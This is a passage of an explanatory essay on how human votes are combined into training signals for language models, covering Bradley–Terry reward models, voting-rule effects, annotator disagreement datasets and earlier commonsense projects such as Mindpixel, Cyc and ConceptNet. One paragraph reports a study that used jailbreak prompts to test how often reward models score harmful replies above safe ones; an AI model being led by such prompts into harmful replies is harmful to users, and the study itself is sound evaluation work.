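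Dawid and Skene's method also requires people to have judged enough of the same items, because it distinguishes reliable people from unreliable ones by comparing their answers.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Reward models usually rest on a formula that carries the names of Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the mathematics back further, to Ernst Zermelo in the 1920s. The model gives every answer a score r, the reward, and assumes that

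P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ turns any difference between scores into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50 percent, 1.10 gives 75 percent and 3 gives 95 percent. To fit the scores, a developer adjusts the reward model so as to make the following loss as small as possible, added up over all the comparisons in the data:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

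Suppose the 20 people see two answers to the question "Is soup a meal?" and 15 prefer A, which says yes, to B, which says no. If both answers have the same reward, the total loss is 13.9. Widening the gap in A's favor lowers the loss on 15 comparisons and raises it on the other five. At a gap of 1.10 the total is 11.2, but at a gap of 3 it rises to 16.0, because the model assigns a very low probability to the choices five people made. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability that a person prefers A equals the observed share, 0.75, which happens at a gap of ln(0.75 / 0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.10.

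Only the difference between scores has a meaning. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) points out that adding the same number to every score leaves all the predictions unchanged. A reward of 4 can therefore be interpreted only by comparing it with the rewards for other answers, whereas Mindpixel's 0.5 could be interpreted on its own.

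For a single pair, however, the two rules give the same information on different scales. If d is the Bradley–Terry gap, then Mindpixel's value is 2σ(d) − 1, so a gap of 1.10 converts to about 0.5. This match is closer than one would expect between a volunteer website and a method for training language models, but it's probably because there are few sensible ways to turn a proportion into a score.

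| Rule | 15 of 20 say yes | 150 of 200 | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mindpixel's value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| ConceptNet 3's score | 11 | 101 | 1 | 21 |
| Dawid–Skene probability of "yes", if everyone is right 75% of the time | 0.99998 | Almost 1 | 0.5 | Almost 1 |
| Bradley–Terry gap | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 | Grows without limit |

ConceptNet 3's score rises with the number of voters even if the share who agree stays the same, and a statement with an evenly split vote scores the same as one that nobody has reviewed. In the Bradley–Terry model, no finite gap between two scores best fits a unanimous vote, because a wider gap always lowers the loss. A common remedy is to add a penalty for large scores.

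The model differs from Mindpixel once there is a third answer. If people prefer A to B by three to one, and B to C by three to one, the two score gaps add up to 2.20, and the model predicts that people will prefer A to C by nine to one, but they may not. Mindpixel could not make this kind of error, because its value for one statement implied nothing about any other. Pukdee and colleagues prove that when no set of scores fits the votes, training finds the scores whose predictions come closest to the observed shares, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data. They also show that scores are easier to learn when people prefer one answer by a clear margin and when chains of comparisons connect all the answers.

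Sometimes even the best-fitting scores describe a group's preferences poorly. Suppose a third of people rank soup above salad above pasta, a third rank salad above pasta above soup, and a third rank pasta above soup above salad. Two thirds then prefer soup to salad, two thirds salad to pasta, and two thirds pasta to soup. By symmetry, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores give all three dishes the same reward, as if nobody had a preference. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a cycle of this kind to show that Bradley–Terry scores cannot represent some groups' preferences, even when every person in the group is consistent.

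### Different groups can produce the same votes

A gap of 1.10 could come from 20 people who are all torn, or from a group in which a quarter firmly disagree. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) show in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous votes between two options determine the average preference, but not what they call persistent disagreement, the variance between different people's typical votes. Their measure of the average preference runs from −1 to 1 and equals 2p − 1. When the average is 0.5, persistent disagreement can be anything from 0 to 0.75.

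All three groups in the table would be expected to produce 15 votes out of 20 for A.

| Group | Persistent disagreement | Chance that a person asked twice gives different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is torn and picks A three times in four | 0 | 37.5% |
| Three quarters always pick A, and a quarter always pick B | 0.75 | 0% |
| Half always pick A, and half have no view and guess | 0.25 | 25% |

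Asking some people the same question twice shows whether a group is split because its members waver or because they firmly disagree. Letting people abstain shows how many have no view. Saravanan and colleagues prove that a developer who needs to know both must collect both kinds of data. They tested their method only on simulated votes, so they did not face annotators who remember their first answer and repeat it.

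Halpern and colleagues, who survey several related results, report much the same limit. One comparison per annotator is not enough to tell an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing views. Two comparisons per annotator are enough under fairly mild conditions, and the time people take to answer may also help. The older projects' scores would not have separated the two cases either. Mindpixel's raw votes might have, if the site had kept a record of who cast each one and had asked some questions again.

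### What changes with one label per comparison

Developers rarely ask 20 people about the same pair of answers. Xiao and colleagues say that usually only one person labels each comparison, because a second label would roughly double the cost. The observed share choosing A is then always 0 or 1. If three quarters of people would choose A, a single label will still favor B a quarter of the time, and nobody can tell from that label alone that it is the minority view.

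A single label on its own would push the gap toward infinity, as a unanimous vote does. In practice the other comparisons limit it, because one network scores every answer and cannot easily learn a separate gap for each of many similar pairs. Suppose the data contain 20 slightly different questions about whether soup is a meal, each labeled once by a different person, and 15 of the labels favor yes. A network that treats the questions as alike will learn a gap of around 1.10 for all of them.

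Aggregation therefore still happens, but across similar items instead of repeated votes on one item. This makes much better use of a fixed number of judgments. Mindpixel combined 20 votes because they were about the same sentence, while a reward model combines votes to the extent that its network represents the answers as similar. Developers have no list of which votes were combined. When no two annotators judge the same pair, developers also can't calculate how much people agree about it.

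### One reward for people with different aims

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, asked what a reward model learns when its input leaves out something that affects the votes. They call this missing information hidden context, such as who the annotator is or whether annotators were told to prefer the more helpful answer or the less harmful one. They proved that fitting Bradley–Terry scores to such votes ranks the answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer beats the other answers.

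*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses a small vote to show why the method of combining answers matters. Two people prefer red to green and green to blue. Three people prefer blue to red and red to green. If a color gets one point each time a person ranks it above another color, red gets 7, blue gets 6 and green gets 2. Red wins, although three of the five people put blue first.

Fitting Bradley–Terry scores to these votes puts red about 0.31 above blue, so the model predicts that 58 percent of people prefer red to blue, when only 40 percent do. This happens because the loss is lowest when each color's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate. Red has the highest average because everybody prefers it to green, so it must get the highest score, even though it loses to blue directly.

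The theorem assumes unlimited data, equal weight for all pairs, and a score for each answer that training can set freely. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly, so the Borda count is best taken as describing the general tendency.

A Borda count depends on which other options are in the pool. If green had not been an option, blue would have won by three votes to two. With a language model, the pool consists of answers the model generates, and Halpern and colleagues discuss the case where many of them are paraphrases of each other. Adding another paraphrase can change the scores of unrelated answers, even though nobody's opinion has changed. One proposed correction gives an answer less weight the more near-copies it has, but somebody then has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as near-copies.

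Voters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the three people who like blue best pretended to prefer green to red, blue would win with a total of 6, against 5 for green and 4 for red. An annotator who understood the rule could do the same, though with thousands of annotators one person's influence would usually be small.

Votes also don't show how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. For a minority, the information could decide whether they can afford college. Because comparisons count each preference equally, the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even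 with unlimited data. They also prove that the ranking by reward matches the ranking by average benefit if the hidden differences affect all answers in the same random way. The grant example doesn't meet this condition because income affects people's view of the grant far more than their view of other topics.

They also tested the effect on a public dataset from Anthropic. In one half, raters had chosen the more helpful of two answers, and in the other, the less harmful one. They used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful reply, and counted how often a reward model scored the harmful reply above a safe one. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness data did so 52 percent of the time, one trained only on the harmlessness data 4 percent, and one trained on both 25 percent. The combined model received no information about which question a rater had been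 answering, so it averaged over the two.

Their remedy is to have the reward model output a range of possible scores for each answer. Answers on which the hidden context matters tend to get a wide range, and a cautious developer can judge each answer by the low end. In one version this brought the figure down to 13 percent, while accuracy at picking the more helpful answer was 66 percent, against 68 percent for the ordinary combined model. These results come from choices between prepared replies, so they don't establish how a chatbot trained on the scores would behave.

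Halpern and colleagues mention the classic complaint that Borda's rule favors bland options most people can accept over distinctive ones that some love and others hate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) similarly refers to "smoothing over sharp disagreement". Whether that is a fault depends on the use. A bland answer may suit a public information service but not somebody who wants help with a poem.

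Xiao and colleagues defend current practice by proving that when each pair of answers has exactly one label, an answer that wins all its comparisons gets the highest reward. A Borda count doesn't guarantee this when there are several voters. The result is correct, but it concerns the labels, not the population they came from. In the color example, if a randomly chosen person settles each pair, red wins both its comparisons 40 percent of the time, while blue, the majority's favorite, does so only 36 percent of the time. A reward model that reproduced the labels accurately would therefore still put red first more often than blue.

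If several people do label each pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend keeping only the majority's choice. The reward then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win, and blue comes first. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers already do this. For soup, however, this method deletes the five dissenting votes before training starts, so the reward model would have no record that anyone objected.

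Another option is to give up the single score. Nash learning from human feedback trains a model directly on the predicted outcomes of comparisons, to find a mix of answers that no other mix would beat on average. It would choose blue in the color example. In the three-way cycle over dinner, it would suggest each dish a third of the time, which at least reflects that people disagree.

All these results let the score of each answer vary freely. A real reward model calculates every score from the same set of parameters, so it can rank two answers in the opposite order to a unanimous vote. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) builds on a 2024 proof for linear reward models, which score an answer by a weighted sum of its features. In that proof, every voter prefers one answer to another, but the model gives the preferred answer the lower reward.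 Because voters disagree about other pairs, training penalizes large differences in score, and the parameters are fitted mainly to the pairs that are most common or whose answers differ most. The model may then rank two very similar answers in the wrong order. Hollender and Kraiczy show that the same failure can occur with some more flexible models, including small neural networks.

They also show that choosing the comparisons carefully can prevent this failure in linear models, in an idealized setting where the pairs cover every direction of difference evenly. These proofs show that the failure can happen, but not how often it happens in a large reward model. Mindpixel could not have failed this way, because votes on other statements did not affect the value of a statement that all 20 people had called true.

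## What was done when people disagreed

When five of 20 people vote "false" on "Soup is a meal", a developer can go with the majority, average all the votes or treat the five as unreliable. The sensible choice depends on why the five voted that way, and there are at least four possible reasons.

| Cause | Why somebody might vote "false" | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | They misread the sentence or clicked at random | Asking them again, or asking more people |
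| An ambiguous question | They took "a meal" to mean a full dinner, while others took it to mean any food at mealtimes | Rewording the question |
| Missing context | They pictured a small cup before the main course, while others pictured a large bowl with bread | Describing the soup |
| A real difference in belief or values | They understood the question, pictured the same bowl and still think a meal needs something solid | No change to the question; the developer has to decide whose view to use |

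Vote counts don't distinguish these causes, but a developer can often tell them apart by asking again. Random clicks change from one day to the next, and a clearer question reduces disagreement that came from the wording. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends repeated judgments for this purpose and advises researchers to record who disagrees with whom, on which items and how confidently, before they decide how a system should respond.

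With only a few annotators, it is rarely possible to tell a difference in judgment from a mistake. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines online posts labeled by three annotators each, focusing on the distinction between hateful and merely offensive posts. When the annotators split two to one, the dissenter may have a different threshold for hatred or may have misread the post, and three votes aren't enough to tell which.

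### Mindpixel kept what people shared

In July 2001, a critic on a mailing list told McKinstry that Jesuit priests and neo-Nazis would give very different answers, and that Mindpixel had no control over who was answering. McKinstry replied that, for the time being, only items with fairly uniform consensus mattered, because he was looking for what the Jesuit and the neo-Nazi had in common. The critic also objected that 20 people could confirm a belief in God without making God any more real. McKinstry answered, "I'm not measuring reality. I'm measuring our shared conception of reality."

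This policy made sense for McKinstry's planned fitness test. A program that denies that people have heads is easy to detect. But if people split evenly on a statement, a program that answers at random will match their behavior exactly, so contested statements are nearly useless for detecting a program that is guessing.

Consensus depends on who votes. Mindpixel's members were people with internet access in 2001 who liked the idea of training a computer, and the critic guessed that they were somewhat more affluent than average. Even a group that took part could easily go unnoticed, because a panel of 20 may include none of its members and a single dissenting vote looks the same as a wrong click. Penalizing dissenters would make this worse by giving them a reason to hide their opinions.

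McKinstry kept the contested items in the database, with values near zero, and described any contradictions there as real contradictions in people. In the same message, McKinstry mentioned possibly giving users an objective test later and paying more attention to those who scored well. That might have improved the answers to factual questions, but the database would no longer have measured what people in general share.

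### Cyc gave each claim a context

Cyc's developers at first put all assertions into one pool, which became a problem when the assertions came into conflict. They solved this with microtheories, which are named contexts within which a set of assertions holds. Lenat gives the example of the rule that you can usually see other people's noses, which assumes that the people involved can see and that there is enough light. A separate context for total darkness contains the assertion that you cannot see anything. The two assertions look contradictory, but each is correct under its own assumptions.

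Cyc could import an assertion from one context into another, attaching any assumptions that the two contexts didn't share. When it imported the rule about noses into the dark room's context, for example, it added the condition that there must be enough light, so the rule had no effect there. By 1995 Cyc had hundreds of long-lived contexts, including ones for weddings, camping trips, supermarket shopping, a fictional world with vampires and a young child's idea of physics. If arguments still conflicted, Cyc collected those for and against a conclusion and compared them, instead of adding up numerical certainties.

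An ontologist could handle missing context about soup by writing one microtheory for restaurant menus, where soup is usually a starter, and another for lunches at home. They could handle ambiguity by splitting "meal" into two concepts. Real differences of belief are harder. Cyc's language can express that a person or a country believes something, so an ontologist could give each side of a religious dispute its own microtheory. But this wouldn't show how many people are on each side, and somebody would still have to choose which microtheory a program uses to answer a question about the dispute.

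Cyc's ontologists also had to notice disagreements themselves, because they had no votes from outsiders. Mindpixel's votes showed where people disagreed, but not why. The two methods would have worked better together, with votes to find the contested assertions and ontologists to work out what the voters had assumed.

### ConceptNet and people who eat with chopsticks

In their paper on ConceptNet 3, Havasi and colleagues asked whether "a fork is used for eating" holds in places where people use chopsticks. They left such questions open. Taken literally, the statement is still true there, since a fork in Beijing is still for eating. "People eat with forks" does not hold there, though to someone who grew up with forks it sounds like the same fact. A contributor in Massachusetts would have had no reason to add "in some countries" to either statement.

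ConceptNet had no equivalent of Cyc's microtheories to hold such a condition, but it did record the language of each statement. Related projects, including the Brazilian one and GlobalMind at MIT, made cultural differences easier to see. GlobalMind collected statements in Korean, Japanese, Chinese and English. Researchers could compare what people in different places thought worth saying about breakfast or weddings. Language is only a rough guide to culture, though, because English speakers in India and the United States would have contributed to the same collection.

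The Global Study of Everyday Norms, a much larger survey, now provides better evidence about everyday conduct. Between July 2023 and May 2024, 25,422 people in 90 societies answered questionnaires in 41 translations. They rated 150 scenarios, which combined 15 behaviors with 10 situations, on a six-point scale of appropriateness. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) judges models against these ratings, and its title states the main result. On average, 70 percent of the respondents in each society were students, so the samples were not nationally representative. Students in different countries may well resemble each other more than older people do, so the survey could understate how much norms vary.

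### Hesitation over contested statements

A vote can be divided because people firmly disagree with each other or because each person is unsure. The 2008 experiment by McKinstry and colleagues gives some evidence about which was happening with Mindpixel's statements. Participants heard the questions in random order and answered by moving a mouse from the bottom of the screen to a "YES" or "NO" box in one of the upper corners, while the computer tracked the mouse's path. The researchers swapped the two boxes for 54 participants to make sure that the direction of movement didn't matter.

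The researchers measured how irregular the sideways movements were using sample entropy, which is higher when it is harder to predict how a short pattern of movement will continue from how it continued before. Entropy was highest for questions that divided the participants, such as whether murder is sometimes justifiable, and lower for questions on which they nearly all agreed. At least some of the disagreement therefore probably came from people who felt pulled both ways. If everyone had been sure of their own answer, whether "yes" or "no", their hands should have moved about as steadily on the divided questions as on the others.

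However, movements were slowest and most curved for questions that nearly everyone answered "no", such as whether a thousand is more than a billion. A slow answer is therefore poor evidence that a question is contested. The hand tended to bend toward "YES" on its way to "NO". McKinstry and colleagues conclude that people lean toward accepting a statement and must overcome this before rejecting it.

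The relation with entropy is based on only 11 questions, which is few for a general conclusion about contested statements. Wavering also doesn't show why a person wavers. For example, thirty percent said that the sky is sometimes green. Some participants may have hesitated because they were trying to remember a photograph of the northern lights, and others because they weren't sure whether the northern lights would count.

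### How little common sense is shared

McKinstry's policy rested on the assumption that people share a large body of beliefs. Whiting and Watts (2024) tested this assumption in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*. They assembled 4,407 statements from seven sources, including 581 from ConceptNet, 668 from political campaign emails and 709 aphorisms. Each participant gave an opinion on 50 randomly chosen statements and predicted what most other people would think of them. Each statement received about 23 ratings.

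The researchers calculated two numbers for every statement. If p is the share of people who agree with it, then

consensus = 2 × |p − ½|

Consensus is Mindpixel's value with any minus sign removed, so a statement that everybody rejects scores as high as one that everybody accepts. Awareness is the share of people who correctly predict which side the majority is on. A statement's "commonsensicality" is the square root of consensus times awareness. For example, 19 of 22 people agreed that experience is imperative to run a country, and 21 expected most others to agree. Consensus is therefore 0.73, awareness 0.95 and commonsensicality 0.83.

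Plain factual statements about the physical world scored highest. CSSLab's *Commonsensicality*, an account from the University of Pennsylvania lab that Watts directs, reports that people's views of common sense varied surprisingly little with race or political leaning. People judged fairly accurately how many others would agree with technical statements but overestimated agreement on statements about religion, according to CSSLab's *How "Common" is Common Sense?*.

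Whiting and Watts also asked how many beliefs groups of different sizes have in common. Ruomeng Liu (2024) gives the results for a sample of 50 statements in *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, a set of slides for a reading group. About 8 percent of people shared the same views on a quarter of the statements, and almost nobody did on half of them. Since no participant had rated all the statements, the researchers trained a model to predict the missing answers. The model tended to overestimate agreement, so the real figures are probably lower.

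The problem for the commonsense projects is smaller than these numbers suggest, partly because the 50 statements ranged from obvious to contested. Cyc's staff would never have entered "Eighty percent of success is showing up", with which nearly half of raters disagreed. Complete agreement on a long list is also hard to reach. If each of 25 statements has 90 percent support and people dissent independently, only about 7 percent of people will side with the majority on all 25. A database of majority opinions can therefore be right about every statement and still describe the full set of opinions of very few people. McKinstry's critic had complained that Mindpixel would produce an "average" human, and this result suggests that few actual humans would match it.

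In 2025 Nguyen, Watts and Whiting put the same questions to 35 language models. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* scores each model as one more participant, by how often it agrees with the human majority and how often it predicts that majority correctly. Over two thirds of the models scored below the median human. The best one, Mixtral-8x22B, outscored 64.5 percent of people. All these models are now old, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

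The more lasting part of the work treats a model as a simulated population. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 90 percent, the researchers count this as 90 percent of a population agreeing. They compare the resulting commonsensicality scores with the human ones. The best correlation was .43, while two random halves of the human sample correlated at .60. Each half had only about 12 ratings per statement, so .60 is a lenient standard that understates the models' shortfall.

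Many of the models gave nearly every statement a probability close to 0 or 100 percent, while people's answers were more evenly spread. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that training on instructions and human feedback pushes models toward a single well-rewarded answer. They didn't test this by comparing models before and after such training, but it would fit with what reward models learn from divided votes.

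### How often annotators agree

Early RLHF projects reported disagreement mainly as an agreement rate, which is how often two people judging the same item give the same answer. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that the annotators who produced the training data agreed 72.6 percent of the time. A separate group that had not taken OpenAI's screening test agreed 77.3 percent of the time, so screening doesn't explain the agreement. Detailed written instructions and a shared chat room for questions may have helped the first group.

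Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports about 63 percent agreement between the company's researchers and its crowdworkers, which the researchers considered poor. This figure does not measure agreement among the crowdworkers themselves. Anthropic had also largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The gap between the two companies' figures therefore doesn't show which had the more careful workers.

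With two options, people who guess at random agree half the time, so even 73 percent leaves much disagreement. If a large group splits as in the soup vote, with 75 percent saying "true", two people drawn at random from it will agree 62.5 percent of the time, which is close to Anthropic's figure. But a dataset would also produce that figure if everybody agreed on a quarter of the items and guessed on the rest. An agreement rate can be the same in such different situations, so it's of little use for deciding what to do.

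In *Safe RLHF* (2023), the question itself was clearly part of why people disagreed. The paper compares two ways of collecting judgments on the same kind of answers. Crowdworkers agreed 61.65 percent of the time when they gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00 percent of the time on helpfulness and 66.53 percent on safety. If one answer is more useful and the other is safer, a person asked which is "better" has to decide how much each quality counts, and people decide differently. Splitting the question removed some of that disagreement, but about a third of the judgments still conflicted.

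### What annotators disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined individual votes in two datasets where earlier researchers had mostly used the combined votes. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each answer in about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues inferred preferences from the difference in scores. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators favored different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. By this measure, 39 percent of the MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of the HelpSteer2 pairs diverged.

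They then read samples of the diverging pairs and assigned causes, often more than one to a pair.

| Cause | Share of diverging pairs, MultiPref | Share of diverging pairs, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer that some annotators missed or minded less | 14% | 24% |
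| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

One prompt asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database program. One answer described what such a server does, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. The request is ambiguous, and both readings are reasonable. Another prompt asked whether gold or silver makes a better gift, and the answers were 356 and 53 words long. The better answer depends on how much the person asking wants to read, and an annotator who didn't write the prompt has to guess.

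Zhang, Wang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements to individual predilections rather than annotator errors. They inferred the causes from the answers, without asking the annotators, and agreed only moderately with each other when labeling the same examples. Some of what they call predilection could also come from missing context. An annotator who prefers a 53-word answer may be imagining a hurried shopper, and might choose the longer answer for someone with more time. But carelessness can't be the main explanation, because so much of the disagreement concerns visible differences in length and layout.

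Reward models largely failed to distinguish conflict from agreement. In one model trained on HelpSteer2's combined labels, the scores of two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when no annotator objected to the majority's choice, and by 1.34 when some annotators strongly preferred each answer. The gap was much smaller, at 0.86, when most annotators called the pair a tie.

Like Siththaranjan and colleagues, the researchers trained reward models that predict a range of scores. These models were better than standard reward models at telling diverging pairs from pairs with high agreement, scoring 0.16 higher on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Developers can use them to flag contested requests, but still have to decide what the model should do with those requests.

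### Datasets that record who disagrees

To tell an individual's habit from a difference between groups, researchers need to know which votes came from the same person and something about that person. The 2024 dataset PRISM was designed for this. Its 1,500 participants in 75 countries talked with language models and rated the answers from 1 to 100. As *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) points out, such ratings show how strongly a person prefers one answer and how they would rank the rest, which choosing a favorite out of four does not.

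Participants in PRISM, however, mostly judged answers to different prompts, so the data rarely show two people disagreeing about the same thing. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced a larger dataset, Community Alignment, in which at least ten people judged answers to each of 2,582 prompts. Annotators also explained their choice in 44 percent of the comparisons. These explanations can reveal what an annotator was assuming, which Mindpixel's votes and ordinary preference comparisons cannot.

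| | Anthropic's 2022 dataset | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Share not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Votes identifiable by person | No | Yes | Yes |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

Recording more votes does not help if the answers offered are all alike. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four answers to everyday prompts. The researchers had selected three of the four to reflect contrasting values or a balance between them. Choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts in English. Nearly all the models' answers leaned toward secular values and individual self-expression,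 and they matched the preferences of only 41 percent of participants.

This uniformity limits what annotators' votes can show. Some people who write "I'm struggling with a loss" would like a reply that draws on their faith, while others would prefer a secular one. If all the candidate replies are secular, believers can only choose the one they dislike least, and their votes will look like agreement. When the researchers sampled sets of four answers in the usual way, only 15 percent of the sets on average included one that reflected traditional values. Asking a single model to write four answers representing diverse values raised this to 60 percent. Mindpixel was less exposed to this problem because contributors wrote the statements themselves, so a believer could type one about faith.

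*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a format very close to Mindpixel's, asking 20 Malaysians to mark answers as acceptable or not acceptable instead of choosing a winner. Each of 107 prompts had three answers and three judges. For 79 percent of the prompts, at least two answers each had majority approval, and a system that keeps only the most popular answer would discard the other acceptable ones. For instance, a Malaysian asked about independence may accept both 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and 1963, when it joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

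Chua and colleagues found that 79 percent of the prompts had two or more answers approved by a majority. This shows that people often find several answers acceptable, which a forced choice conceals. It does not establish their interpretation that the discarded answers reflect different cultural and historical perspectives. Participants accepted 65 percent of all the answers they saw, and if each person had accepted each answer at random with that probability, about 80 percent of the prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved answers. The evidence for distinct perspectives has to come from the reasons participants wrote down and from larger panels.

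### Collective Constitutional AI

The closest modern counterpart of Mindpixel's format is Collective Constitutional AI, an experiment that Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project announced in October 2023. They invited about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people can submit short statements and vote agree, disagree or pass on each other's. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

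The procedure resembled Mindpixel's, but these statements described how an AI should behave, and participants could pass, which distinguished having no opinion from disagreeing. Polis also recorded who cast each vote and used this to sort participants into groups that tended to vote alike. It found two such groups. The organizers then favored statements with support in both, using a measure that multiplies the groups' shares of agreement.

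That measure can give a very different result from a simple majority. Suppose one group has 700 members and the other has 300. If everyone in the larger group supports a statement and everyone in the smaller group rejects it, the statement has 70 percent support overall but scores 1 × 0, or zero. A statement with 80 percent support in each group scores 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. Mindpixel would have given the two statements fairly similar values, 0.4 and 0.6.

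Most statements had broad support, and the organizers turned them into a list of principles. About half the ideas overlapped with the principles Anthropic had written for its own model. The public's list put more weight on balanced information and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Statements about whether an AI should put the common good above individual liberty divided the groups and did not make the list. Anthropic then trained one model on the public's principles and another on its own. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias.

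Like McKinstry, the organizers kept what people agreed on and set aside the rest, but they also used statistics to check that the agreement extended across groups. The check depended on the sample, so a group too small to form its own cluster of voters, or one that the organizers never invited, could not block a principle.

### Consensus or several groups

There are good reasons to train a model only on what most people accept. On factual questions, a minority view is often a mistake, and a model that repeated it to the people who hold it would mislead them. Some views, such as the neo-Nazi's, don't deserve a model of their own. When one system serves everybody, its basic rules ought to be acceptable to people who disagree about much else. Measuring consensus also takes fewer votes, because a developer doesn't need enough from every group to separate its opinions from noise.

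The main weakness of this approach is that a chatbot has to respond to contested requests, whereas McKinstry could leave contested statements out of a test without harming it. Any answer the chatbot gives will have some length and will either mention faith or omit it. If developers drop the pairs on which annotators disagree, the model's behavior on such requests will depend on whatever it learned from other data.

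An overall vote can also hide differences between groups. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49 percent favored keeping privileges for the Bumiputera (Malays and indigenous peoples) and 48 percent favored equal treatment. Mindpixel would have stored this result as a value near zero. But 73 percent of the Malay respondents supported the privileges, while 65 percent of respondents from East Malaysia supported equal treatment. A model given only the overall result would have little basis for explaining the dispute.

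Modeling several groups requires someone to define them, and demographic categories may be the wrong ones. In the study by Whiting and Watts, such categories had little to do with how far people shared common sense, and Zhang, Milli and colleagues found wide variation inside every country. Predicting each annotator separately avoids the need for categories. However, *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) reports that these predictions are less accurate for annotators who tend to disagree with everyone else, the people this approach is supposed to help. Having more training data from an annotator made no significant difference.

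Much of the disagreement in current data doesn't require a choice between these approaches. If people want answers of different lengths, the model can follow the user's stated wishes, and if a prompt has two readings, it can ask which one the user meant. This is closer to Cyc's method of finding the missing assumption than to voting. However, current evaluation methods can discourage models from asking. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that language models acting as judges tend to give lower scores to answers that ask for clarification, even when human annotators are split on whether asking was right.

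The remaining disagreements are over values, among people who have understood the question. Consensus seems the better basis for limits on what a model will do for anyone, provided that developers look for it across groups and not just in the total. It is a poor basis for answering questions about religion or politics, where a fair answer often has to describe several positions. Developers need the individual votes in both cases. The first public release of HelpSteer2 left out examples with high disagreement and gave only combined labels for the rest. Zhang, Wang and colleagues could study the disagreements only because the dataset's creators had kept the original annotations and agreed to release them.

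## Why people took part and what it cost

How a project motivated people affected who contributed to its dataset, how carefully they answered and what they chose to write about. Cyc paid salaries, Open Mind relied on goodwill, Mindpixel promised shares, and some later projects turned the questions into a game.

### Salaries at Cyc

In June 2001 Cycorp had a staff of 65, including about 20 philosophers and smaller teams trained in subjects from theology to physics, according to *Birth of a Thinking Machine*, a *Los Angeles Times* profile (Hiltzik, 2001). One of the philosophers, Charles Klein, joined in 1999 after seeing an advertisement for "ontological engineers" in the quarterly *Jobs for Philosophers*. He typed in assertions about abstract concepts such as belief and answered Cyc's prompts for clarification. "People who do this enjoy the process of decoding thought," he said.

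Paying staff kept them long enough to learn a formal language and let Cycorp assign topics that no volunteer would pick for fun. But it also left a few dozen people with unusual tastes and training to decide what counted as common knowledge. A philosopher who enjoys analyzing "I like to go shopping" word by word may be very good at stating an assumption precisely, but this skill doesn't show that other people share the assumption.

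At first MCC, the research consortium, paid the salaries and asked for little more than a progress report once or twice a year. After 1994 Cycorp had to find customers. MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp* (2005) reports that about half its revenue came from US government agencies and the rest from companies, mostly for software that searches several databases with one query. Cycorp's 54 employees owned all its stock, so no outside investor could demand a quick product. But customers still influenced the work. Lenat estimated that perhaps half of the funding moved Cyc in the direction it needed to go.

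The contents of the knowledge base changed too. *Knowledge Begets Knowledge*, by Witbrock, Matuszek and colleagues at Cycorp, describes a project in which people with a little training, some of them volunteers, entered half a million assertions about terrorist attacks. That was nearly a quarter as many as the 2.2 million assertions Cyc held on all subjects in mid-2004. The subject was of obvious interest to government agencies, but few of the assertions can have been common sense.

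### Goodwill at Open Mind

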